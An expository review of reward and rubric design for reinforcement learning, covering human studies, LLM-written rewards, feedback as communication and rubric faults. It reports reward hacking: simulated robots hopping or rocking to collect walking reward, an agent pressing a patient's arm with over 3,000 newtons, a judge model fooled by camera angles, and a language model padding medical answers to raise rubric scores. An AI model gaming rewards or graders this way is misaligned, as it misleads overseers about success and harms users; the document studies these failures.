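Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave 11 practitioners the harder task of adjusting eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. Everyone saw pairs of example landings, which landing the expert preferred, and the return of each under the current weights. Six people also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the target 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent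 for agents trained on the other five people's rewards.

This difference was statistically significant but is based on very few people. The 20 percent has a standard error of 20 points, as it would if one person had a perfect result and four failed completely. Still, the control group could have worked out the coefficient from what was on the screen, so just adding up the disagreements for people seems to help. The coefficient saved little work, since participants changed their weights an average of 44 times with it and 50 times without it.

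The same paper therefore has a computer choose the weights, using a smoothed version of the coefficient that training can maximise directly. From 148 of the expert's choices between landings, the computer found weights that led to a 70 percent success rate, similar to the rate people achieved with the coefficient. Training with the game's standard reward led to a 100 percent success rate.

### When language models write the rewards

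Language models can now do much of the trial and error. A model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's code, and drafts several reward functions. A program trains an agent on each one, and the model uses the results to revise the best draft. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing such methods, and notes that rewards from these methods typically do far better than ones written by people. In one round on a button-pressing task, eight drafts produced agents with success rates from 0 to 89 percent. Most of the methods tested trained 40 agents per search, whereas the participants in Hungry Thirsty tried about four rewards each.

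Somebody still has to define success. Five of the six published methods in the comparison receive the benchmark's own score while they search, and on some tasks that score is a reward function that came with the simulator. If that reward function contains a mistake, a better search will find the mistake sooner.

The paper found such mistakes in HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots. Of 67 trained agents, 9 earned more than 75 percent of the available reward for walking or crawling, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. To rule out training as the cause, the researchers scripted some movements by hand. A robot that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place earned about as much reward as the trained agents. In another simulator, an agent that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force,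 roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Facing forwards and not injuring the patient are requirements that seem too obvious to write down.

Only two people rated the behaviour, and both had co-written the paper. They agreed well on whether an agent had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but less well on whether it had moved naturally (0.54). Their ratings are weak evidence of what people in general would accept. The hopping result depends much less on these ratings, because a robot rocking in place is obviously not walking.

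More rounds of revision improved the agents but did not generally bring the rewards closer to the reference rewards. This would be expected if many different rewards can train the same behaviour, but it means the final code may be a poor guide to what the person who described the task wanted. The sixth method replaces the benchmark's score by using a vision-language model to evaluate videos of the agents, which introduces new ways to fail. In the study, a model judge scored clips whose camera angle hid whether the task had succeeded, and the researchers discovered this only when people looked at the clips.

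## Do people treat reward as a sum to maximise or as a message?

A learning agent tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, but many people who give rewards don't seem to be thinking of a total. They use rewards to comment on what the learner just did or should do next, much as parents praise a toddler, and they expect the learner to understand. An agent that maximises the total can therefore learn bad behaviour even if the person never rewards a bad step.

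Most of the evidence comes from people who trained simulated learners by hand, one reward at a time. Their task was more like a designer's than the business students' was, but they did not have to write a whole reward function in advance.

### A loop made of good steps

In the courtyard, the paved path to the door takes five moves, and reaching the door earns 10 points. Suppose the designer also praises the robot with 1 point whenever it takes one of the path's first four steps forward, and gives nothing for steps back. Without discounting, walking straight to the door earns 4 + 10 = 14 points. A robot that rocks back and forth between two of the path's squares earns 1 point every other move, so it reaches 14 within 28 moves and can keep earning forever, even though the designer rewarded only steps in the right direction.

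Discounting limits what the loop is worth. Let the praise be p points and γ = 0.9. On the last square before the door, the robot can take 10 points now or keep stepping back and forward, which returns

0.9p + 0.9³p + 0.9⁵p + … = 0.9p ÷ (1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.7p

The robot therefore never delivers the parcel if p is more than about 2.1. This threshold is just over 0.2 with γ = 0.99 and about 5.8 with γ = 0.75. With γ = 0, the robot considers only its next reward and always walks forward. A penalty for stepping back that is as large as the praise also removes the loop.

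### Encouragement and guidance

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Participants could guide the robot only by sending it rewards between −1 and 1, either in general or by clicking on an object to show what the reward was about. The learning algorithm treated both kinds of reward as feedback on the current situation.

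Fifteen of the 18 players rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray while it was still on the shelf. They presumably meant "use this next", since an empty bowl on a shelf is not progress towards a cake. The algorithm could not interpret a reward as a suggestion. The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but they also said that clicking on an object told Sophie what the message was about, which may have invited suggestions.

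On average, 69.8 percent of players' rewards were positive, and most players favoured positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, before the robot was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, or that they gave up on negative rewards because the robot did not seem to respond to them.

Later experiments, reported by Thomaz and Breazeal in 2008 and summarised by MacQuarrie (2012), support both explanations. When players could also aim a reward at the robot itself, their positive and negative rewards evened out, as one would expect if some of the earlier praise had been encouragement. When the robot could undo an action, players felt less ignored after a negative reward, and the robot learned faster. Giving players a separate way to offer guidance made teaching much more efficient.

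All but one of the original 18 players taught Sophie to bake the cake. The algorithm used a discount factor of 0.75, which makes loops less attractive. Many players stopped clicking on objects once they noticed that it made no difference.

### Praise and short-sighted learners

Generous praise causes more trouble for an agent that plans further ahead. In a task that ends at a goal, reaching the goal also ends the praise, so an agent that expects more praise has a reason to avoid it. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the problem of "positive circuits".

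Knox and Stone noticed that earlier researchers had avoided this problem by making their agents discount future rewards heavily, a pattern nobody had pointed out before. Discount factors for programmed rewards are rarely below 0.9, but several projects that used human rewards chose 0.7 or 0.75. One used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13 percent of its value. Knox and Stone's earlier method, TAMER, uses a discount factor of 0. It learns to predict how much reward a person would give for each action, then takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

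A short-sighted agent depends on people to tell it which steps are right. If someone blocks the paved path, a robot that has learned only which steps earned praise cannot find another way to the door. Knox and Stone therefore also tested tasks that continue after the agent reaches the goal. If the parcel robot starts a new trip as soon as it reaches the door, arriving no longer cuts off future rewards. With praise of 3 points, a full trip earns 22 points in five moves, or 4.4 a move, while rocking back and forth earns 1.5 a move.

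In tasks like this, agents that took distant future rewards into account learned successfully from human rewards, which no earlier method had managed. However, the positive bias caused problems again when the agents updated their estimates mainly for nearby states. An agent that has not yet estimated the value of a full trip may still stay where it can collect praise nearby.

### Teaching a dog that adds up its treats

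A reward loop is not enough to show that people mean their rewards as messages, because someone who was trying to set up incentives could create the same loop by misjudging how rewards add up. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tried to separate these explanations by comparing two kinds of learner. One maximises its total reward. The other treats each piece of feedback as evidence about the behaviour the teacher wants:

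P(π | feedback) ∝ P(π) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π) × …

Here π is a possible target behaviour, and fᵢ is the feedback for taking action aᵢ in state sᵢ. Suppose a teacher praises right steps 90 percent of the time and wrong steps 10 percent of the time. Each instance of praise for a step forward then multiplies the odds that it was right by 9. This learner uses praise only as information, so it has nothing to gain by going back to get the same praise again.

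In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online trained virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. They saw 24 single moves, each by a different dog, and responded to each on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. They also judged whether a dog would prefer various mixtures of feedback, such as two scoldings and two praises, to no feedback. Judged by participants' own answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that was worth repeating. In a follow-up with 80 people, loops were about equally common when the scale offered only physical rewards and punishments (36 of 40 people) and when it offered only praise and scolding (35 of 40).

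The better test had people train dogs that learned from their feedback. In each of three experiments, 180 people taught one of six learners, four that maximised reward and two that treated it as a message. People successfully taught the learners that treated feedback as a message. They also taught the maximisers to stay on the path, but those dogs mostly collected praise there without entering the house. A simulated teacher that rewarded arrival at the house and punished wrong moves succeeded with all six learners, so the task was possible for each of them.

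People did not reduce their praise for steps along the path when a reward-maximising learner exploited that praise. In general, the better an algorithm was at maximising reward, the worse people did at training it. Presenting the learner as a four-year-old boy instead of a dog made little difference. This is good evidence that people were not managing a system of incentives, although some may have seen that something was wrong and not known how to fix it.

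Not everyone was commenting on individual actions. In the first experiment, 15 of the 39 people rewarded right moves and punished wrong ones, but another 16 rewarded any move onto the path, even one that led away from the house. Neither of the researchers' two models predicted the second pattern, though it resembles how trained participants in Hungry Thirsty ranked states from best to worst. The study gives better evidence that people don't treat reward as a sum than that they all send the same kind of message.

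People may also treat punishing each other as a message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues, in *Punishment*, found that people expect a punishment that sends a message without imposing any loss on the offender to work as well as one that imposes a loss. This finding applies to designers only by analogy. For learning systems, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) built algorithms that interpret feedback according to the trainer's teaching strategy. A model of the designer can also use this idea.

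### When a learner mistakes advantage for reward

Reinforcement learning has a quantity that behaves much like a comment on an action. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the learner usually does in the same state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the return from taking action a in state s and then acting as usual, and V is the return from acting as usual from s onward. If the learner's usual behaviour is optimal, the best action in each state has an advantage (Q − V) of 0 and any worse action has a negative advantage.

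In the courtyard with no praise, 10 points at the door and γ = 0.9, V is 10 on the last square before the door. Stepping back leads to a square worth 9, so Q is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and the advantage is −1.9. Stepping forward along the path has an advantage of 0 at any distance from the door.

If people's praise matched advantage exactly, it would fall to zero once a learner always acted correctly. Ho and colleagues tested something close to this with 41 people and a dog that improved on a fixed schedule. Praise for correct steps along the path fell steadily, but after seven perfect days it was still around 0.4 on a scale that went up to 1. Advantage explains the decline, but not why people kept praising the dog once its behaviour was perfect.

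The difference also matters when a system learns a reward function from people's choices between pairs of short clips, a method that developers use for both robots and language models. The method usually assumes that people prefer the clip with more total reward. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox and colleagues ask what the system learns if people instead prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose actions are closer to the best available.

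For example, in one clip the parcel robot correctly takes the first three steps along the path. In another it starts next to the door, steps back, steps forward and goes in. The second clip earns 10 points and the first earns none, but a person who judges by regret will prefer the first because the robot makes no mistakes in it. A system that assumes people compare totals can explain this choice only by rewarding the steps forward themselves or penalising steps back, so it learns the advantage and treats it as the reward.

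With perfect estimates, maximising the total still produces the right behaviour despite this mix-up, because no behaviour can earn a total advantage above 0 and only perfect behaviour earns 0. Knox and colleagues investigate whether this could explain why the usual assumption works well in practice even though it describes people poorly.

The loop can return when the estimates are imperfect. Choices between clips of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to every step, because it raises both totals by the same amount. Suppose the system's estimates are all 2 points too high, so a step forward is worth 2 and a step back from the last square is worth 0.1. Entering the door then earns 2 points and ends the trip, while rocking back and forth gives a total of (0.1 + 0.9 × 2) ÷ 0.19 = 10, so a robot that maximises the sum will keep rocking. A robot that treats the numbers as advantages and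 takes the highest-scoring action at each step still enters the door, because the constant doesn't change which action scores highest.

### Literal and pedagogic designers

A learner that treats people's behaviour as evidence of what they want has to decide how much to infer from it. Milli and Dragan compare two assumptions about people in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019). A literal person just pursues the objective, while a pedagogic person chooses behaviour that will teach the objective to a robot. The robot is also called literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of person it assumes it is observing.

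Suppose a designer shows the parcel robot a route, and the robot must work out whether the designer cares about the flowers. A designer who cares about them and is simply walking to the door will usually take the path. One who is trying to teach the robot might make a wide detour around the flower bed to make the reason obvious. The probabilities below are invented.

| Designer | Through the bed | Path | Wide detour |
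|---|---|---|---|
| Literal, cares about flowers | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Literal, does not care | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Pedagogic, cares about flowers | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Pedagogic, does not care | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

If the designer is equally likely beforehand to care or not, a literal robot that sees the designer take the path puts the probability that they care at 0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.39), or 69 percent. A pedagogic robot puts it at 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.20), or 33 percent, because it assumes that a designer who cared would probably make a detour. If the designer was only walking to the door, the pedagogic robot has treated the choice of path as a message when it was not one. The opposite mismatch, in which a literal robot watches a designer who is trying to teach it, does less damage here, because the robot still puts the probability that the designer cares at 91 percent when it sees the detour.

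Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds in general. Write U(person, robot) for how well the pair does:

U(literal, pedagogic) ≤ U(literal, literal) ≤ U(pedagogic, literal)

The first step holds because no robot can do better with a literal person than the literal robot does. The second holds because the pedagogic person chooses whatever works best with a literal robot, so behaving literally cannot work better. The result ranks only the mismatched pairs of person and robot. A pedagogic robot would still do best with someone who taught exactly as it assumed, but Milli and Dragan point out that real people differ from the pedagogic model.

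A robot can be "literal" without adding up rewards, if it treats praise as a comment that a step was right and doesn't ask why the teacher praised that step and not another. The difference between a literal and a pedagogic robot matters most when the teacher leaves something out. If Alice doesn't mention lava because she never thought of it, a pedagogic robot will wrongly conclude that she doesn't mind it, because it assumes she was trying to teach it about every danger.

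### When people mean what they specify

People sometimes deliberately specify behaviour that differs from what they would do themselves. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. According to WashU, the researchers' university, each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants and payouts were between $1 and $6. People who believed their choices would train an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. They continued to do so after the researchers told them the training had ended.

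A person who rejects $2 while training an AI may be giving up the money to teach it to be fair. If so, their choices during training are better evidence of what they want from the AI than their ordinary choices would be. A method that assumed people only maximise their own payout would treat the rejection as a mistake.

People can also have worse motives. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants earned more money for reporting higher die rolls. Some reported ten rolls themselves, and others had a machine report them. Two studies, with 597 and 801 participants, gave almost the same results.

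| How participants reported or gave instructions | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions let people benefit from cheating without spelling it out. The dial had seven settings, so someone choosing at random would land on the accuracy end 14 percent of the time. If only that end counted as honest, the dial results somewhat exaggerate the effect. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported rolls. Ignorance does not explain the results for example data, because most people in a separate group correctly predicted what each dataset would teach the machine.

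Whether people are instructing a machine may matter less than the form of their instructions. When another 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, similar to the share among those who wrote rules. The researchers found no evidence that these participants asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people to.

Reward inference needs to treat these cases differently. The dog trainers wanted the dog in the house but gave feedback that kept it on the path, so a method that corrected their feedback would serve their aims. Someone who sets the dial to profit may want the dishonest reports that follow. In that case, a method that assumes they forgot to mention honesty will infer the wrong objective, although a developer may still have good reason to forbid the cheating.

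One way to tell whether people wrote a faulty objective by mistake or on purpose is to show them the resulting behaviour and ask whether they wanted it. Waiting for them to correct their instructions is less reliable, because the dog trainers watched their dogs fail and kept giving the same rewards. Asking works less well for detecting dishonest motives, since someone who chose a vague goal to avoid openly asking for cheating is unlikely to admit wanting it.

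## What errors do people make in writing rubrics?

People who write rubrics forget things that matter to them and misjudge weights, as people do in other decisions. With rubrics, people also often can't say what they want from an answer until they have read a few, because answers in ordinary language vary so much. Controlled studies of people writing rubrics are scarce, and the three user studies described here had 44 participants in total. The other evidence comes from faults in finished rubrics and from what happens when developers train language models on them.

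### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine people who build products with language models write criteria for a model's answers. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and write a sentence about each. Participants used a tool called EvalGen, which suggested criteria, collected their ratings of answers as good or bad, and then searched for automatic checks that agreed with those ratings.

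Participants needed criteria to grade the answers but discovered those criteria by grading, a problem the researchers named criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For instance, two of them first failed any answer that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

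Grading also showed people that a criterion was ambiguous. Everyone had a criterion against hashtags, but if a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted Nike left out of the answer, while another wanted it listed without the # sign. The first participant worked out that requirement only after grading several answers. The tool gave both participants the same check, which only looked for the # sign.

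Some of the drift may have come from the tool. All nine participants had a language model suggest criteria, then deleted some and added one or two of their own, so they were partly finding out whether the model's criteria suited them. Their marks were also an imperfect record of what they wanted. One participant twice marked an answer as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks.

For *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had received help from a dietitian or tutor. Each participant read three requests, such as one for dietary advice for a woman with Crohn's disease, and wrote criteria for a good answer before seeing any answers. They then read three answers to each request and added or revised criteria. Five language models did the same task.

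Before seeing answers, the experts drew on their professional knowledge. One dietitian wanted any recommended cereal to have less than 20 percent of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10 percent of the daily value of fibre and protein. Lay people wrote more about plain language and layout, and the models mostly restated the request.

Reading the answers changed what the experts wrote about. The dietitians had written no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but afterwards they added or revised an average of 4.2. They also responded to particular mistakes. For example, one dietitian added a criterion ruling out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended both to someone trying to lose weight.

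The study had no group that made a second attempt without seeing answers. A second attempt can lengthen a list by itself, as it did for the students whom Bond and colleagues warned about gaps. But a second attempt alone would hardly explain why the dietitians shifted their focus from nutrition to readability, so seeing the answers probably had some effect.

### Is drift learning or overfitting?

A designer who revises a criterion after reading answers may have discovered something they wanted all along, or may have fitted the criterion to those few answers, so that it works badly on others. Szymanski and colleagues raise this question because experts, lay people and models all began to write criteria about features they could see in the answers. For example, after reading an answer with bulleted lists, a dietitian added a criterion that asked for one. Perhaps the dietitian had always preferred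 lists, or perhaps they would have asked for any tidy layout they saw.

*EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence of overfitting. In the study, 15 practitioners at one company wrote criteria for three kinds of text: summaries of articles, invitations to an office party, and a chatbot's answers about company policy. A language model applied the criteria, and the practitioners revised them until they were satisfied. When they scored answers one at a time, their most common change was to make a definition more specific (37 percent of changes).

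Many of the criteria became too specific to reuse. For an article about the auction of a dress from *Gone with the Wind*, one participant's criterion was that a good summary describes the dress Vivien Leigh wore and gives the price and date. Any summary of a different article would fail. The study encouraged this by showing people several summaries of one article and letting them stop when they were happy with the results. A designer who writes a separate rubric for each question can reasonably be this specific, but it is a mistake to use such a criterion for a whole class of questions.

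Some participants changed their own marks to agree with the model, often after reading its explanations. These changes may also reflect learning. One participant thought the model had applied their criterion more accurately than they had, and had exposed gaps in their quick first reading. But someone who adjusts both the criteria and the marks until they match no longer has anything to check the rubric against.

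A designer can test a revised rubric for overfitting by marking new answers without looking at it, then comparing those marks with the rubric's. If the rubric agrees with the designer on 19 of the 20 answers they had already read but on only 12 of 20 new ones, much of the revision was overfitting. If it also agrees on about 19 of the new ones, the designer has learned something that applies more widely.

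This test can miss a lowered standard. The two people who changed their rule from requiring all items to be proper nouns to requiring most may have realised that the original rule was too strict. Or they may have got used to a weak model's mistakes, in which case new answers from the same model would also seem acceptable. Answers from a better model or a person would help the designer tell which happened.

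Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would stop drift, because people's criteria depended on what the model happened to write. They compare this to courts, where new cases keep changing what a rule means, and note that teachers also revise their rubrics as they mark. The problem is harder to avoid in training, because the system's answers change in response to the rubric. Even a designer who reads many answers before training may not see the ones the trained system will give.

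One of Shankar and colleagues' participants thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria, whereas Szymanski and colleagues want experts to write their criteria first so that the answers do not narrow their thinking. A designer can do both by writing a list of criteria, reading varied answers, revising the list and keeping the original for comparison. The designer can then check whether each change was intentional, such as replacing a criterion about sugar content with one about bullet points.

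### Nine ways a rubric can fail

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of finished rubrics into nine types. The examples in the table are invented and show each type in a rubric for answers about a feverish child.

| Failure | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | A vague term has no definition or example | "The answer is reassuring" |
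| Ungrounded verification | The marker must check a fact but has nothing to check it against | "Gives the right dose", with no dosing table |
| Non-atomic criterion | Several requirements share one mark | "Gives the dose and the warning signs" |
| Missing criterion | Nothing covers part of the request | The parent asked for a short answer, but no criterion covers length |
| Rigidity | The criterion is stricter than the request | "Recommends an ear thermometer" |
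| Redundancy | Two criteria reward the same thing | "Is easy to read" and "Uses clear language" |
| Hackability | Padding can earn full marks | "Lists at least ten warning signs" |
| Misalignment | The criterion rewards something nobody asked for | "Explains how the body produces a fever" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor criteria can make up for failing the main one | Layout counts for more than warning signs |

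The categories came from experts' criticisms of 85 rubrics. A language model proposed a first set, which the experts revised over several rounds. People wrote the rubrics in two of the five collections and models generated those in the other three, so the list shows what can go wrong with a rubric but not how often people make each mistake.

Subjective language caused trouble for people in the study by Ashktorab and colleagues. When participants judged whether a party invitation was inclusive, some wanted it to mention every winter holiday, others wanted it to mention none, and one took inclusiveness to mean keeping gifts under $40. None of them was necessarily wrong, but if a team writes only "the email is inclusive", whoever marks the answers will decide which meaning counts.

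Aich and colleagues also tested whether a program could diagnose the faults. They took 60 expert-written rubrics, half for professional work and half for command-line tasks, and introduced known faults into them. A simple statistical classifier using 17 measurements of each rubric identified the type of fault 75 percent of the time. A language model that read the rubric identified it 57 percent of the time.

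The classifier had an advantage over the language model because its measurements compared each damaged rubric with the undamaged original. The language model had only one version, as a designer with a faulty rubric would. It also reported a fault in 82 percent of the undamaged rubrics. The researchers count these reports as false alarms, but nobody had established that the originals were free of faults, and the researchers argue in the same paper that some of them had badly ordered weights.

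### Do expert rubrics give the most points to what matters most?

Aich and colleagues illustrate bad weighting with an invented rubric for a memo on whether to freeze a project for outside review. The rubric gives 5 points for the correct filename, 5 for reporting a particular figure, 5 for clear headings and 1 for the right recommendation. A memo with the wrong recommendation can still score 15 out of 16, or 94 percent.

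To look for this problem in the 60 real rubrics, the researchers had a panel of five vote on whether each criterion was essential to the task. They turned the votes into a score:

necessity = (n − N/2) ÷ (N/2)

Here n is the number of panel members who called the criterion essential, and N is the size of the panel. With a panel of five, a criterion scores 1 if everyone calls it essential, 0.2 if three do and −1 if nobody does. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between each rubric's weights and these scores. The correlation is negative when less necessary criteria tend to have higher weights.

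The weights followed the panel's view only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.195. In 12 of the rubrics, the panel gave every criterion the same score, so there was no order to compare. Ten of the other 48 had a negative correlation, and Aich and colleagues describe these as expert rubrics that weight their criteria backwards.

However, all five panel members were personas simulated by one language model, GPT-5.5, which had also invented them from the task description. For a task about emergency heart care, they included a medical director, a paramedic and a cardiologist. The personas are likely to share the model's blind spots, so their votes are not independent. The finding is therefore that 10 of 48 expert rubrics differ from GPT-5.5's judgment of what matters most, and the expert may have been right in any of those cases. The researchers repeated some of their other tests with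 models from two other companies, but not this test.

Even if the panel were always right, the ten reversals look more like random error than like experts systematically getting their priorities backwards. The rubrics averaged about 15 criteria each. If the underlying correlation were 0.195 in every rubric, chance variation across 15 criteria would have a standard deviation of about 0.27, and about 11 of the 48 rubrics would come out negative. The experts' weights were only weakly related to the panel's votes, so chance could reverse the order in some rubrics.

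A criterion can also be essential without deserving many points. If a program can read a report only when the filename is correct, the filename is essential, but a designer probably wouldn't want it to count as much as the contents. Adding up points cannot express this kind of requirement. In the average rubric, an answer could fail the lowest-weighted essential criterion, meet all the others and keep 95 percent of the score. This is due more to the length of the rubrics than to careless weighting, since failing one of 15 equally weighted criteria leaves 93 percent.

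Designers can make a criterion a true requirement by giving a total score of zero to any answer that fails it. For the feverish child, a good candidate would be that the answer contains no dangerous falsehoods. If designers made too many criteria into requirements, nearly every answer early in training would score zero, and the system would have little to learn from.

### Higher scores and worse answers

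Omissions do the most damage when a system trains on the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical questions. The reward was the rubric score, based on a larger model's marking of each criterion. Afterwards, three leading models from different companies compared the trained model's answers with the original model's.

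These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they didn't.

The judges also rated the answers on seven-point scales without using the rubric. Training had made the answers more complete but worse in every other respect.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
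| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause lies in what the rubrics rewarded. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Those that require the marker to check the truth of a claim, or require something to be absent, carried 8.6 percent. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of the others fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The approximate effect on the score, in percentage points, was

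0.902 × 14.9 − 0.086 × 2.0 ≈ 13.3

so the system gained a great deal by adding content and lost almost nothing by adding mistakes.

Changing the weights would probably not have been enough. If each group had carried half the total weight, the same changes would still have raised the score by 0.5 × 14.9 − 0.5 × 2.0, or about 6.5 points. This is only a rough check, because the system might have learned to answer differently under those weights. But the judges saw a large decline in quality that was barely reflected in scores on the existing criteria, which suggests that the rubrics had no criteria for many of the new faults.

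A program, not people, generated these rubrics from model answers for a collection called RubricHub, so the experiment shows the harm omissions can do but not how often people make them. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a medical test, and showed the same tendency to a less extreme degree. When the researchers sorted the HealthBench criteria, presence criteria carried 76.1 percent of the weight and the others 22.5 percent.

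Rubric writers understandably focus on what an answer should include rather than what it should avoid. A doctor can list the five things that an answer about fever should mention, but could never list all the false or distracting things it might say. Laboratory studies found that people leave out about half of what matters to them, but the master lists in those studies consisted mostly of things to seek. Designers may forget an even larger share of the things to avoid.

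The evidence is limited because the judges were all models and the researchers trained only one system for each setting. The link between presence criteria and lower quality is a correlation, since nobody trained a second system on more balanced rubrics. Model judges are known to favour long answers, but that bias can't explain why they preferred the original model, because training had made the answers much longer. In a similar experiment with science questions, the damage was smaller, but the trained model still won only 37.6 percent of comparisons on overall quality.

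Badly written criteria did further damage when the model marking answers against them was weak. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the training with GPT-4o-mini as the marker. Its scores kept rising while the stronger judges' scores levelled off. Overall quality on the medical questions fell by 2.26 points, compared with 0.95 in the matching test with the stronger marker. Across all their experiments, the researchers examined 53,447 cases in which the marker gave credit that every judge refused. In 36 percent of these cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.

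A compound criterion combines two or more requirements, a fault that Aich and colleagues list as "non-atomic". People can easily write one by accident. "Gives the dose and says how long to wait between doses" seems like one requirement to a person who always thinks of the two together. Splitting the criterion makes marking more reliable, but the designer should also divide its weight between the parts, because otherwise the split can double its influence on the score.

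### Do people write better rubrics than models?

Language models now draft many rubrics, so designers must decide whether to write criteria themselves or check a model's. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written and model-written criteria on 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one. The researchers deliberately kept difficult pairs, such as those in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident.

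For each request, two people each independently wrote a short list of yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then combined the lists, keeping only criteria that both agreed on and removing any that were vague or unnecessary. Most of the final rubrics had four to six criteria.

Without a rubric, models picked the better answer in roughly 40 to 50 percent of pairs, no better than guessing. Models that wrote their own rubric first reached about 58 percent. With human-written rubrics, accuracy was about 27 percentage points higher than with the models' own. Extra computation helped much less when models wrote the rubrics than when people did.

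The models were good at turning explicit instructions into criteria but often missed what a request implied. Someone who asks for a walking tour for elderly visitors presumably wants places to rest, even if the request doesn't mention them. Szymanski and colleagues found the same weakness in models from 2024, whose criteria seldom went beyond what the request said. Designers also tend to leave out such obvious wants, but RubricBench's writers had instructions to look for them, which may largely explain why they did well.

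The comparison overstates the advantage of human rubrics in other ways too. Three people worked on each rubric with detailed guidelines, while a typical designer works alone and in more of a hurry. Human preferences also decided which answer counted as better, so the people who wrote rubrics may have benefited from sharing the tastes of those who chose. The models tested included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and stronger models may have narrowed the gap since.

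The result also matters for criteria drift, because it shows that people do not always need to see outputs before writing useful criteria. The annotators had not read the answers they would be judging, yet their criteria separated good answers from bad ones much better than the models' did. The researchers later checked some rubrics against other answers, especially on safety and reasoning, so seeing outputs may explain a little of the annotators' success.

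### Repairing a rubric

Comparing two answers can reveal a missing criterion. A designer who sees the fever rubric give a perfect score to both a sound answer and one with a dangerous falsehood has to ask why the sound answer is better, and the reason is the missing criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues point to methods that use such comparisons to add criteria while a system trains. Their developers argue that a rubric fixed in advance misses faults that appear only as the system changes. These methods let criteria drift on purpose, which carries the same risk of fitting the rubric too closely to the latest answers.

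Recent proposals address different errors. When a rubric omits faults, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria that penalise specific kinds of bad content. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest showing designers examples from several tasks before they settle on a wording, so that criteria don't become too narrow. Szymanski and colleagues suggest using a language model to turn vague reactions into checkable statements, though some of their participants had left criteria broad on purpose to mark points that needed discussion. To find bad weights, Aich and colleagues use a simulated panel's view of which criteria are essential and calculate how much of the score an answer keeps after failing one. A designer can do this calculation by hand, using their own view of what is essential.

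Automatic measures of rubric quality can mislead designers too. When Aich and colleagues merged pairs of criteria, the average relevance of each criterion, one of their measures, rose because a merged criterion touches on more of the task. A program that revised rubrics to raise this number would produce compound criteria, which weak markers give too much credit for.

None of these four papers tested whether a repaired rubric trains a better system. To find out, researchers could train one copy of a model on the original rubric and another on the repaired one, then ask judges who have seen neither rubric to compare the answers. The judges should include people who know the subject, because a panel of models may miss the same problems as the model that did the repair.

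## How can a method infer the true objective from a flawed one?

Inverse reward design treats a written reward function as evidence of the designer's true objective, and the strength of that evidence depends on where the designer tested the function. For example, if a designer tests her robot only on grass and dirt, her reward function is evidence of how she feels about those terrains but not about lava.

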